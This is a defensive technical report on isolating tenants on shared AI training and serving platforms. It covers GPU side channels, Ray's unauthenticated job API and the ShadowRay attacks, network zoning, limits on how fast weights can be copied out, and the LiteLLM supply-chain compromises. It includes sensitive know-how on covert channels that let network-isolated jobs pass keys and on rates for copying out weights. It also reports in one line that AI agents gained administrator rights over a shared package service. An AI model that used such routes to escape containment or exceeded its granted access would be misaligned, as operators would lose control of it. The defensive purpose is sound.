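A tenant can sometimes learn about a neighbour without escaping its own boundary. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs didn't clear a small, fast memory between programs, and the researchers used what remained to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. They didn't find the flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs, and the affected makers released or planned fixes. Operators can reduce the risk from similar flaws by resetting a GPU before another tenant uses it.

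*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports a newer leak between MIG instances on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a CPU and a GPU. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of the CPU's memory and moves busy regions into GPU memory. All MIG instances share the counters and the driver that moves the data. By measuring delays in its own work, one tenant could identify a neighbour's language model with around 90% accuracy and estimate the length of the text it was processing to within 4.6 tokens on average.

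The same hardware lets two cooperating programs in different instances exchange about 8,500 bits per second. At that rate, copying Beam's 7.7-terabyte checkpoint would take about 230 years, so the channel is too slow for stealing a large model. But a 256-bit key would take about 0.03 seconds, so a job without network access could pass a key to a neighbouring job that has access.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share the fast NVLink interconnect. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require tenants to share the physical link. NVIDIA's first point is reasonable for tenants who can tolerate a neighbour knowing which model they run. Competitors, or jobs that must stay cut off from the network, shouldn't share a GH200. vGPU would give each tenant its own driver,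 but it isn't available on this hardware.

Virtual machines don't stop every leak either. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* demonstrates timing leaks across containers and virtual machines through files cached in the host's memory. Sandboxes started from the same image may use one cached copy of its files, and gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies. For sensitive workloads, separate copies or separate nodes prevent this sharing.

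Model-serving software can leak information through its prompt cache, which stores intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts with the same text. Reuse makes the response begin sooner, so if customers share the cache, someone can send a guessed prompt and infer from a quick response that another customer recently sent it. In 2025, Gu and colleagues at Stanford detected caches shared between users at seven commercial model services.

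The remedy is to give each customer a separate cache, which vLLM supports by mixing a customer-specific value into cache lookups. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes one developer whose coding agent read 99.3% of its input tokens from a cache, which cut the bill by 88.6%. Since one developer's work can reuse this much, separate caches would probably keep most of the saving for this kind of use. They would lose the saving from instructions that many customers have in common.

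### Bristol's shared machine and Thomson's separate clusters

At Bristol, Watson and colleagues separate tenants on one supercomputer. Each job that uses the fast network gets a numbered communication domain, and the switches keep the job's traffic within it. A plugin ties the number to the pod's network namespace, which identifies the pod's part of the network. Programs inside the pod can't change this namespace. In a preliminary attack test, a third container tried to join two others' traffic using the correct number and service identifier, but failed because it was in a different namespace. This protection added no meaningful latency to the Kubernetes figure above.

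For sensitive research data, the Bristol design also uses two clusters per tenancy. An access cluster receives requests, and an isolated cluster without a direct public connection runs them.

Jobs using the fast network run in a privileged namespace because they need libraries from the node's own disk. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this undermines the cluster's isolation and propose narrower admission rules as a remedy. A privileged pod that took over its node could probably defeat the network isolation there too. The design also depends on a device manager that has had no project activity for over a year, and each network card can support only three isolated pods.

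*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Thomson Reuters' family of language models, describes a different arrangement with three clusters. One handles ordinary CPU work and controls the platform, another runs only GPU jobs, and the third runs the code that models write during evaluations. The third cluster has no internet access and no route to internal systems, so even an agent that controlled all of it would have no direct network path to the model weights. The system that delivers tasks to that cluster and collects the results still needs careful protection.

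During training, small model-written shell commands still run on the training cluster, inside Apptainer, a container program common in supercomputing. The commands can't see the machine's files or use the network, and they can write only to a temporary folder. A kernel flaw, however, could expose training data or weights. Moving these commands to the sandbox cluster would remove that risk but could slow training.

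Chen and colleagues also spread model serving over 11 clusters. Each one either routes requests or runs models, which limits how far a failure spreads but leaves more clusters to manage. Keeping the GPUs in a separate cloud adds cost because data has to travel between clusters. From February to August 2026, jobs on the GPU cluster read 16.13 petabytes, but a local cache reduced the transfer from the main cloud to 278.7 terabytes. The team estimates that this saved over $1.4 million. A cache that holds datasets and checkpoints needs the same protection as the main store.

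A platform could combine the two designs. Separate clusters are better for untrusted code, particularly if it needs no GPU. Bristol's network isolation suits trusted training jobs that must share one fast machine, provided the operator first removes the need for privileged pods.

### What separation costs in idle GPUs

Separation leaves GPUs idle when one tenant can't use another's spare capacity. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a university cluster of 219 GPUs divided into 12 parts with fixed quotas. GPU use averaged 19.8% over one week, yet short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes. Some of the waste probably came from jobs that used their own GPUs poorly rather than from the division.

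Peng and colleagues estimated the cost of running a coding model on four GPUs. The total cost was 43.8% higher than using a commercial model service if the GPUs were dedicated and 40.1% lower if they were shared, so the dedicated option cost about 2.4 times as much as the shared one. The estimate covers one developer and includes labour, so a busy team would see a smaller difference.

On the example platform, the number of idle GPUs depends heavily on how finely the operator divides the machines. Suppose each of the 60 researchers runs an experiment that needs two GPUs. Together they need 120 GPUs, or 15 full nodes. Giving every experiment its own node would take 60 nodes and leave 360 GPUs idle. If the operator instead assigns nodes to six teams of ten researchers, each team needs 20 GPUs and gets three nodes, which leaves four GPUs idle per team, or 24 in total.

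Suppose each researcher also keeps a small interactive session open that needs one MIG instance. With seven instances per GPU, 60 sessions fit on nine GPUs. If teams can't share a GPU, the sessions need 12. The three extra GPUs are worth using because they keep leaks between MIG instances within a team.

Reserving capacity for busy periods leaves more GPUs unused. If the 80 data-processing GPUs are busy half the time, separating them leaves an average of 40 idle that training jobs could otherwise borrow. This spare capacity would absorb most of the slowdown from virtual machines. If the 320 serving GPUs are 60% busy on average, another 128 are idle. Together with the 27 from experiments and interactive sessions, that makes 195 of the platform's 1,600 GPUs, or 12%.

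Lending whole nodes can recover some of this. If serving lends 16 eight-GPU nodes to training for eight hours each night, and each of the two handovers takes 20 minutes, training gains about 939 of the 1,024 GPU-hours. At each handover, the operator must reinstall the node's software, reset its GPUs and replace its credentials. Otherwise an intruder from a training job could still be on the node when it goes back to processing customers' prompts.

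The table below applies these figures. Where a workload fits more than one row, the operator should use the stronger separation.

| Trust in the code | Data within reach | Separation | Idle GPUs on the example platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed tools in interactive sessions | One team's ordinary data | Containers, with MIG shared only within the team | 3 |
| Unreviewed experiments by staff | One team's ordinary data | Containers on nodes reserved for the team | 24 |
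| Reviewed code for a flagship run | Unreleased weights | Nodes reserved for the run | Almost none while the run fills them |
| Reviewed serving code | Customers' prompts and released weights | Separate cluster, whole GPUs, one prompt cache per customer | 128 before lending |
| Programs that open strangers' files | Only the files they process | Virtual machines in a separate cluster | 40 |
| Model-written code that needs no GPU | Only its own task | Virtual machines in a separate cluster without GPUs | 0 |
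| An outside customer's code | Data the operator must not see | Confidential virtual machines on dedicated nodes | 6 for a customer who needs 10 |

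## Dividing the network and guarding the shared services

A tenant with its own nodes is still exposed if other tenants can reach its programs over the network. On AI platforms, many of those programs run whatever code another machine sends them. Operators therefore have to decide which machines may communicate, and then protect the few services that every machine uses.

### Why distributed frameworks trust their network

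In distributed frameworks, a worker receives a function from another machine, runs it and returns the result. Developers often built these frameworks for one team on a private network, so they left authentication out or made it optional.

According to Ray's *Security*, anyone who can reach the ports of the dashboard, the Jobs service or Ray Client can run arbitrary code on the cluster. The Jobs service accepts work, and Ray Client connects a researcher's program to a remote cluster. Ray's processes also send each other Python objects, which they serialise (convert to bytes) with cloudpickle. Cloudpickle builds on Python's pickle format, and loading a pickled object can run code inside it, so a worker that loads an object from a peer may also run code from that peer.

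Ray's developers leave isolation to whoever runs the platform, and tell them to keep Ray on an isolated network and run only trusted code. Encrypting the traffic doesn't replace that isolation. A Ray cluster is a group of Ray processes, often much smaller than the Kubernetes cluster it runs on. It can run several jobs at once but doesn't isolate them, so workloads that need isolation should have separate Ray clusters. A whole Ray cluster counts as one component on a blast-radius map.

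### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In November 2023, security researchers published five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale, which develops Ray, fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, is that Ray accepts jobs without authentication. Anyscale says in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that this is "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug".

Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run code that people send it, so anyone who can reach the dashboard is already inside the security boundary. The company had also held back authentication because it feared that users would rely on it and neglect network security, but it promised to add authentication as an extra layer.

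In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers were exploiting Ray's missing authentication. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, written for Oligo, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) accept that Ray's behaviour is safe on a trusted network but say users often deploy it elsewhere. OSV's vulnerability record, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and still marks the entry as disputed after an update in October 2026.

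Anyscale correctly argues that a login check does little against an attacker who already controls a worker, but its argument assumes a closed network, and Oligo found many that were open. The OSV record lists only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. A scanner that matches version numbers could therefore pass a newer release that accepts jobs from anyone, so operators have to test whether the port accepts connections.

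### The ShadowRay campaigns

Oligo named the attacks ShadowRay. In the first campaign, which began by late 2023, the attackers stole secrets and mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines. In early November 2025, Oligo found a second campaign by different attackers, though Lumelsky and Elbaz think it may have started in September 2024. GitLab removed the attackers' repository on 5 November, but they had a new one on GitHub by 10 November. That one disappeared on 17 November, and they opened another the same day.

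In both campaigns, the attackers got in through Ray dashboards that were reachable from the internet. They could then use Ray's own scheduler to reach every node in the Ray cluster without needing a second flaw. A rule that blocked incoming traffic by default would have kept them out. Operators should also measure GPU use independently of Ray, because on one compromised cluster the dashboard showed GPU use of 0% while a hidden program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory.

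Counts of exposed servers vary widely. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reports 315 affected hosts worldwide on 28 March 2024, while Oligo reported thousands of exposed servers the same month. For November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz give both "more than 230,000" and "over 200,000" and describe the growth as tenfold, although tenfold growth from a few thousand would produce only tens of thousands. The larger counts come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and include some honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The counts show that exposure is common, but they are poor estimates of how many real clusters attackers could take over.

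An operator can check a particular cluster more reliably with a free tool that Anyscale announced in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022 new verification tooling available*, after Oligo's first report. The tool tests whether an outside machine can connect to Ray's internal ports. If one can, the Ray project advises shutting the cluster down and warns that anything the cluster had access to could be at risk. Responders should therefore replace the credentials the cluster's jobs held as well as close the port.

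### Whether Ray now has authentication

Ray has had built-in authentication since version 2.52.0. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced it on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo's report on the second campaign. Every request must carry a token that all parts of the cluster share.

Saglam called the feature "opt-out", which suggests it was on by default. But VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* points out that it stays off unless the operator sets `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`, and rates this default 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Ray's later documentation agrees and gives a timetable for changing it:

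| Ray version | Authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | None built in |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Available, off by default |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On by default for local clusters only |
| 2.61 | On by default for every cluster |

As of 29 November 2026, the latest Ray release was 2.60.1, and operators still had to turn on authentication for multi-node clusters, the kind an AI platform depends on. In versions 2.59 and 2.60, the command that starts a cluster's head node uses a token if it finds one. Otherwise, it starts the node without authentication and logs a warning, which a script can easily hide. Explicitly setting every node to use token authentication is safer, because the cluster then won't start if the token is missing.

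The token never expires, Ray stores it as plain text by default, and it crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. An attacker who copies it from one worker can run code throughout that Ray cluster until someone restarts the cluster with a new token. In a run as long as Beam's pretraining, that restart could be 21.9 days away.

The protection can also be incomplete. Ray's *Token Authentication* says developers must add the check by hand to each new HTTP service. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) records an earlier gap, in which the dashboard in versions up to 2.53.0 accepted some delete requests without authentication by default. Someone on the same network could use those requests to delete jobs or shut down model serving.

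### Unsafe messages between inference servers

The same trust in peers appears in programs that serve models. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes several inference servers that received pickled objects through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, without checking the sender. Anyone who could reach the network socket that received these messages could run code on the server.

The flaw spread because developers copied code between projects. One vulnerable file in SGLang, an inference server, begins with a note that its authors adapted it from vLLM. By November 2025, the projects had responded in different ways:

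| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research framework | No fix |

Some of these repairs protect better than others against a compromised peer. JSON and msgpack describe data, so loading a message in either format doesn't run code, whereas loading a pickle can. NVIDIA's check blocks senders who don't have a key, but an attacker who takes over a legitimate sender gets its key and can pass the check.

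Lumelsky also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to production inference servers, but many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the total isn't a count of vulnerable inference servers. Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks, but it mainly recommends steps that don't require it: updating the software, authenticating messages, and having the server listen only on the network interface it needs.

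Network rules limit the damage from undiscovered copies of the flaw. Suppose each instance of a model on the example platform spans four of the 40 serving nodes. If those four can exchange messages only with one another, an attacker who exploits the flaw on one node can reach four nodes instead of 40.

### Exposed GPU monitoring

NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter is a monitoring program that publishes each GPU's memory use, power consumption and errors for other systems to collect. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that in October 2026 the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers whose exporters were open to the internet without authentication. The servers belonged to about 300 organisations and represented around $100 million in hardware.

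Anyone who found an exporter could see what hardware an organisation had and how busy it was. A flaw in the exporter, CVE-2026-47483, also let outsiders crash it and possibly slow down work on the same machine. NVIDIA has released a fix. Neither problem gave attackers control of the GPUs, so this exposure was much less serious than an open Ray dashboard. But when an exporter crashes, owners can't use it to see what their GPUs are doing. The fix also doesn't make the measurements private, so only the monitoring system should be able to reach the exporter's port.

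### Blocking traffic by default

The main remedy for all these exposures is to block all traffic and then allow the connections each workload needs. In Kubernetes, an administrator does this with network policies. One policy selects every pod in a namespace and allows no traffic in either direction. Others add exceptions, and a connection works only if the sender's outgoing rules and the receiver's incoming rules both allow it. If one tenant's incoming rule is too broad, tenants with strict outgoing rules still can't connect to it.

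For a training job on the example platform, the exceptions could look like this:

| Connection | Permission |
|---|---|
| Between pods of the same job | All ports |
| From the job-submission gateway to the job | The submission port |
| From the job to storage | Its own datasets and checkpoints |
| From the job to the package mirror and name service | Read requests |
| From the job to its log collector | New log entries |
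| From the metrics server to the job's node | The metrics port |

Network policies limit only addresses and ports, so the storage, mirror and log services have to enforce the finer limits themselves. Like RBAC, standard policies can only add permissions, so one broad exception cancels the limits set by narrower ones. Kubernetes accepts these policies even if the cluster's networking software doesn't enforce them, so a test connection is essential. Pods on the node's own network generally escape the rules, as they do the block on the metadata service, and an attacker who controls the node may be able to switch the rules off. Switches or cloud firewalls should therefore enforce the boundaries between tenants as well.

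A zone is a group of machines behind such a boundary. Giving each tenant its own zone reduces the number of possible connections. The example platform's 200 nodes form 19,900 pairs that could communicate on an undivided network. With five training zones of 30 nodes each, one serving zone of 40 and one data-processing zone of 10, 3,000 pairs remain, or 15%.

Bernsen and Thomas (2024), in *How to secure Ray on Google Kubernetes Engine*, recommend one Ray cluster per namespace, with network policies around each. They consider this sufficient only when the code is trusted and the teams trust each other with their data. Otherwise they recommend separate Kubernetes clusters.

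Having each team write its own policies makes mistakes more likely. Red Hat builds the policies into its AI platform, which automatically blocks traffic from other pods to each new Ray cluster. It also encrypts traffic within the Ray cluster and requires both ends of a connection to prove their identity with certificates. This stops eavesdroppers and outsiders, but a compromised worker can still connect to the rest of its cluster because it has a valid certificate.

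The main objection to blocking connections by default is that a forgotten exception can stop an expensive job. Operators can find missing exceptions by first running the rules in a mode that only logs the connections that would be blocked. The trial should include a failed node and a restart from a checkpoint, because a job may use connections during recovery that it doesn't otherwise need.

### The management network

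Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the server or reinstall its operating system, even when the server is off. An attacker who gains control of these controllers can take over servers without going through Kubernetes. The controllers belong on a separate management network, along with the administrative ports of switches and storage systems. Workloads shouldn't be able to reach that network, and administrators should enter it through one guarded machine that records their sessions.

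This separation is weak on every node because the operating system can usually communicate directly with the machine's own controller. An attacker with administrator rights on the node may therefore be able to change the controller's settings or add an account. If the controllers can also communicate with each other, the management network gives the attacker a route to the other 199 nodes. The switches should block connections between controllers and let the administrators' machine connect to each one.

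### Partition keys on InfiniBand

InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI clusters, needs its own boundaries because its direct memory traffic bypasses Kubernetes' network policies. A central program, the subnet manager, gives each network port a table of partition keys. Each data packet carries one key, and the receiving port discards any packet whose key isn't in its table, so tenants without a common key can't exchange data. The numbered domains at Bristol separate tenants in a similar way on a different network.

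A port joins a partition as either a full or a limited member. Full members can communicate with every other member, while limited members can communicate only with full members. This suits shared storage because, if the storage servers are full members of a storage partition and the training nodes are limited members, every node can reach the storage but can't use that partition to reach another tenant. Nodes that train together should be full members of their own partition.

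InfiniBand also has a default partition that includes every port. If all nodes remain full members of it, the other partitions don't isolate them from each other. Compute nodes should be limited members, which still lets them reach the subnet manager.

An attacker who could change the partition tables could join any partition. The operator should run the subnet manager on dedicated machines and set the management keys that protect each port's settings, so that a compromised compute node can't pose as the manager. When a node moves to another tenant, the operator has to change its partitions before the new tenant's job starts.

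### Authenticated job submission

Researchers can submit jobs through a gateway, without a direct connection to Ray's ports. The gateway can check each person's login, confirm that they may use the requested zone, and record who submitted each job. Network rules let only the gateway reach the submission port.

Behind the gateway, giving each job its own short-lived Ray cluster limits what an attacker can reach with a stolen token. Saglam explains that KubeRay can create a different token for every cluster or job. On the example platform, 300 launches a day would mean 300 tokens, each useless once its job ends. Starting a new cluster takes time, so researchers who run many brief experiments may prefer to use one cluster for a working session.

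Ray can also use Kubernetes permissions. An administrator creates a service account for each user and binds it to a role that permits changes to one named Ray cluster. Deleting the binding removes that user's access without replacing everyone else's token. Either way, submitted code still runs with the job's rights.

### How shared services join separate zones

A service that every zone uses can undo the separation between them. If all seven zones on the example platform install software from one package mirror, an attacker in a training zone who can publish to the mirror can add a malicious package that the other zones will install. The network rules won't stop this because no traffic passes directly between the zones.

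The table below shows how many nodes an attacker could take over from one training worker. The numbers are for the worst case, in which the attacker can take over the whole training zone and every node installs packages from the mirror.

| Arrangement | Mirror has no flaw | Attacker exploits a flaw in the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| One mirror, all zones can publish | 200 | 200 |
| One mirror, zones can only read | 30 | 200 |
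| A read-only copy in each zone | 30 | 30 |

Making the mirror read-only takes fewer resources than giving each zone a separate copy, but it fails if the attacker can become the mirror's administrator, as OpenAI's agents did with a shared package service in June 2026. Separate copies still limit the damage in that case. A central intake service downloads and checks packages, then sends the finished files to each zone's copy. The copies can't send anything back and hold no credentials for other systems.

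An attacker who took over the intake service could still reach all 200 nodes, so the service should accept no connections from tenants. Seven copies of a five-terabyte mirror need only 35 terabytes of storage, less than five of Beam's checkpoints take up.

A package mirror can also let data leave the platform unnoticed. If it fetches missing packages from the internet on demand, part of each tenant's request goes out too, and a compromised job could hide data there. A mirror that serves only packages already approved avoids this problem, but researchers then need a quick way to request new ones.

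Other shared services connect zones in different ways:

| Service | How it joins zones | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Build or data cache | One tenant stores a file that another tenant's job loads | One cache per zone, or one trusted writer |
| Log collector | It processes text from every zone and may send settings back to agents | One collector per zone, forwarding logs in one direction |
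| Metrics server | It connects to every zone and may hold their credentials | One server per zone, sending only measurements to a central display |

Log agents should be able to add entries but not read or delete them. Otherwise an attacker in one zone could read secrets from another tenant's logs or erase evidence. Staff who search the central log store may need access to every zone's entries, so the store should have the same protection as the most sensitive zone.

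A planned change in Ray could let an attacker who breaks into a metrics server move on to the clusters it monitors. According to Ray's documentation for version 2.61, collecting metrics requires the cluster's token by default from that release on. The same token permits job submission, so a central metrics server that collects from 30 Ray clusters would hold credentials to run code on all of them. Ray has a setting that lets only metrics be read without the token. With that setting and a network rule that admits only the metrics server, an operator can collect measurements without letting the server run jobs.

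Separate caches also duplicate data, so if five training zones need the same 20-terabyte dataset, the platform downloads and stores 100 terabytes instead of 20. A shared read-only cache filled by one trusted job avoids this, provided all the tenants are allowed to see the data. An attacker who took over that job could alter the data that all five zones use, so the job should do nothing else.

### Limiting how fast model weights can leave

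Model weights are large, so a limit on outgoing traffic can delay their theft. The time needed to copy S bytes at r bits per second is:

t = 8S / r

Beam's 501 billion parameters would occupy about one terabyte at two bytes each. Copying one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

| Data | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
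|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters, two bytes each | 16 GB | 21 minutes | 13 seconds |
| Beam's parameters, compressed to half a byte each | About 250 GB | 5.6 hours | 3.3 minutes |
| Beam's parameters, two bytes each | About 1 TB | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| Beam's full training checkpoint | 7.7 TB | 7.1 days | 1.7 hours |

An attacker doesn't need the full checkpoint to run the model, because a copy that stores each parameter in half a byte is less precise but often still useful. Defenders should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest useful copy.

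The right limit also depends on how quickly defenders can stop a transfer. If they need T seconds and will accept the loss of at most a fraction f of the model, the limit is:

r = 8fS / T

To limit the loss to 10% of a 250-gigabyte copy, a team that needs three days to react has to hold outgoing traffic to about 0.8 Mbit/s. A team that can react within an hour can allow 56 Mbit/s. The attacker who used METR's key went unnoticed for three weeks, which is long enough to copy about 23 terabytes at 100 Mbit/s.

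The limit has to cover the combined traffic at the zone's exit. If each of the 150 training nodes can send 100 Mbit/s, together they can send 15 Gbit/s, enough to copy a terabyte in about nine minutes. The exit must also be outside the workloads' control, because an attacker with administrator rights on a node can remove any limit set on that node.

Training zones send little data outside, so a tight limit on outbound traffic suits them. Serving zones are harder to limit because they must send responses to customers. If the example platform generates 200,000 tokens of text per second, at about five bytes each, the text alone needs 8 Mbit/s. Formatting around each token could multiply that by ten, to 80 Mbit/s. At that rate, an attacker could copy out a compressed 250-gigabyte model in about seven hours.

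An attacker can get around a limit on transfer speed by sending data out slowly. At 1 Mbit/s, or 10.8 gigabytes a day, copying out the compressed model takes 23 days. In a training zone that normally sends one gigabyte a day, a daily total would reveal this quickly. But the serving zone in the example sends 864 gigabytes a day, so the leak adds only about 1% and could pass for normal variation. Serving nodes should therefore connect only to the gateway, which can check that responses are about as large as the text the model generated, though data disguised as ordinary answers may still get through.

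Weights can also leave by routes that avoid the limited exit. Cloud storage may let someone with the right credential copy files directly to an outside account, so the traffic never crosses the organisation's network. The storage must block such copies and accept reads only from approved networks. An approved fast connection for sending weights to another data centre also avoids the limited exit, so it should be open only during a specific transfer and only to a fixed destination.

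## Shipping updates fast without spreading a bad one

Separate networks and clusters offer little protection when malicious code arrives as an update, because the operator's own tools install it on both sides of every boundary. Attacks through the software supply chain (the packages and tools an organisation installs) made up 25% of the significant incidents that Wiz highlighted to customers in the first half of 2026, up from about 10% in the second half of 2025.

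### From a commit to every node

A change starts as a commit, a recorded edit to source code. After a colleague has reviewed it, the build system tests it, builds an image and uploads that to the registry under a tag, a readable name such as `latest`. A deployment tool tells the cluster which tag to run, and each node downloads that image. One compromise can become many at five points:

| Point on the path | How one compromise becomes many | Control |
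|---|---|---|
| Dependencies fetched at build time | Every build includes the bad version while it is available | Lock files, a private mirror, a waiting period |
| Build system with cluster credentials | An attacker who controls one build controls the clusters | Isolated builds, separate rights to build and deploy |
| Changeable image tags | An attacker replaces the image behind a name that many workloads use | Naming images by digest |
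| Automatic pulls | Nodes install the replacement without anyone deciding to | Provenance checks at admission, staged rollout |
| Model files that run code | Every job that loads the file runs the code | File formats that hold only data |

The example platform launches 300 jobs a day, or 12.5 an hour. If every job installs the newest version of a library when it starts, and a malicious version is available for two and a half hours, about 31 jobs will run it.

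Automatic pulls can change software when nobody has planned an update. By default, Kubernetes checks the registry every time it starts a container whose image has the tag `latest`, so a restart after a hardware fault can bring in new code. Beam's pretraining restarted about once every five hours. A job that restarted that often and fetched its image by tag would have a roughly 40% chance of restarting during those two and a half hours. If it did, it would run the bad image on all its GPUs.

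### The PyTorch nightly compromise of 2022

PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, publishes test builds every night. In December 2022, those builds needed a library called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch's maintainers hosted on their own package index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python libraries, and pip, Python's standard installer, gave priority to the public copy. People who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December received a program that collected environment variables, SSH keys and other files.

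The attack worked because the installer could take a package from either of two sources, so the attacker didn't have to break into PyTorch's systems. An installer that takes each package from one fixed source would have avoided the problem. The maintainers renamed the library and reserved the old name on PyPI. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests to many model providers, so it often has access to the keys for those providers. Wiz finds it in over a third of the cloud environments it monitors. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and October 2026.

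The March attack began with an incomplete clean-up at Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, a tool that scans software for known flaws. After an earlier breach, Aqua replaced its credentials over several days without revoking all the old ones at once. Aqua explains in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials. On 19 March, the attacker compromised Trivy.

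LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline. According to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the pipeline didn't specify a version of Trivy, so it ran the compromised one, which stole LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI. LiteLLM also names Trivy as the likely origin but doesn't mention the missing version number. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without having to change its source code.

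LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry, and because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal total of about 1,700. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs at the time took whatever version was newest.

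In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack on LiteLLM to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged* (2026). That is the number of organisations whose data may have leaked, and attackers may have broken into far fewer.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline after March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated tests, separate repositories for validation and release, signed images and Trusted Publishing, which replaces a permanent PyPI token with short-lived credentials for an approved build workflow. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish.

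The second attack started with a mistake made two months after the first. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain that on 27 May a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to LiteLLM's internal platform for AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token allowed changes to every repository and its protection rules, although the agents only needed to propose code changes.

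The attacker used the token to run workflows that collected more credentials, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker tried to change the release process through the normal approvals, and when that failed, used the owner's token to turn the approvals off. The release process then took its source code from a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

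Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so any two engineers could ship bug fixes. Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with owner rights could have removed the rule anyway. Keeping it would probably have made the attack easier to notice, though. Their account also replaces LiteLLM's first explanation, still found in news reports, that the tokens came from log files.

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. It was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Docker images with the malicious code went up at 11:46 and stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials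 for access to AI models.

Security company Socket estimates that LiteLLM is normally downloaded about 23 million times a week, which would be some 237,000 downloads in the 104 minutes the malicious version was on PyPI. The malicious share was therefore about 21%, compared with roughly 46% in March. The drop may mean that more users had pinned their versions, but the counts come from different organisations and may not measure the same thing. Automated builds also download a package many times, so neither total is a count of victims.

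### Fixing versions and using a private mirror

A lock file lists the exact version of every library a program needs, with a hash (a fingerprint of the contents) for each file to be installed. The installer rejects a file whose hash doesn't match. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a common way to record versions, leaves out the hashes.

The list of fixed versions has to include libraries that other libraries bring in, because some users got LiteLLM only because an agent framework depended on it. Build tools such as scanners need fixed versions too. In March, LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it used a fixed list of dependencies. Such a list couldn't help in October, when LiteLLM's own release was malicious.

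A private mirror can enforce approved versions even for jobs without a lock file. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by Mozilla.ai, which makes a rival to LiteLLM, recommends such a mirror and also suggests comparing packages with their published source code. That comparison would have flagged the compromised package in October, because it contained three files that weren't in the source, according to @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). Many harmless packages also contain generated or compiled files, so a person has to review the differences, which is worth the effort mainly for packages that handle credentials.

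### Waiting before installing a new version

A waiting period makes the mirror or installer ignore versions that are only a few hours or days old. PyPI uses three days as its example, while Wiz suggests 24 hours because defenders now find malicious packages faster. Either wait would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases and telnyx, another package in the March campaign. PyPI quarantined telnyx after 3 hours and 42 minutes. GMO Flatt Security says the October attack harmed no users of its service, which holds packages back for three days. The company sells this service, but its claim fits the attack's timing.

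A three-day wait might not have stopped the malicious `torchtriton` package, because people were still installing it five days after its release, over Christmas. A waiting period should therefore supplement fixed versions and sources.

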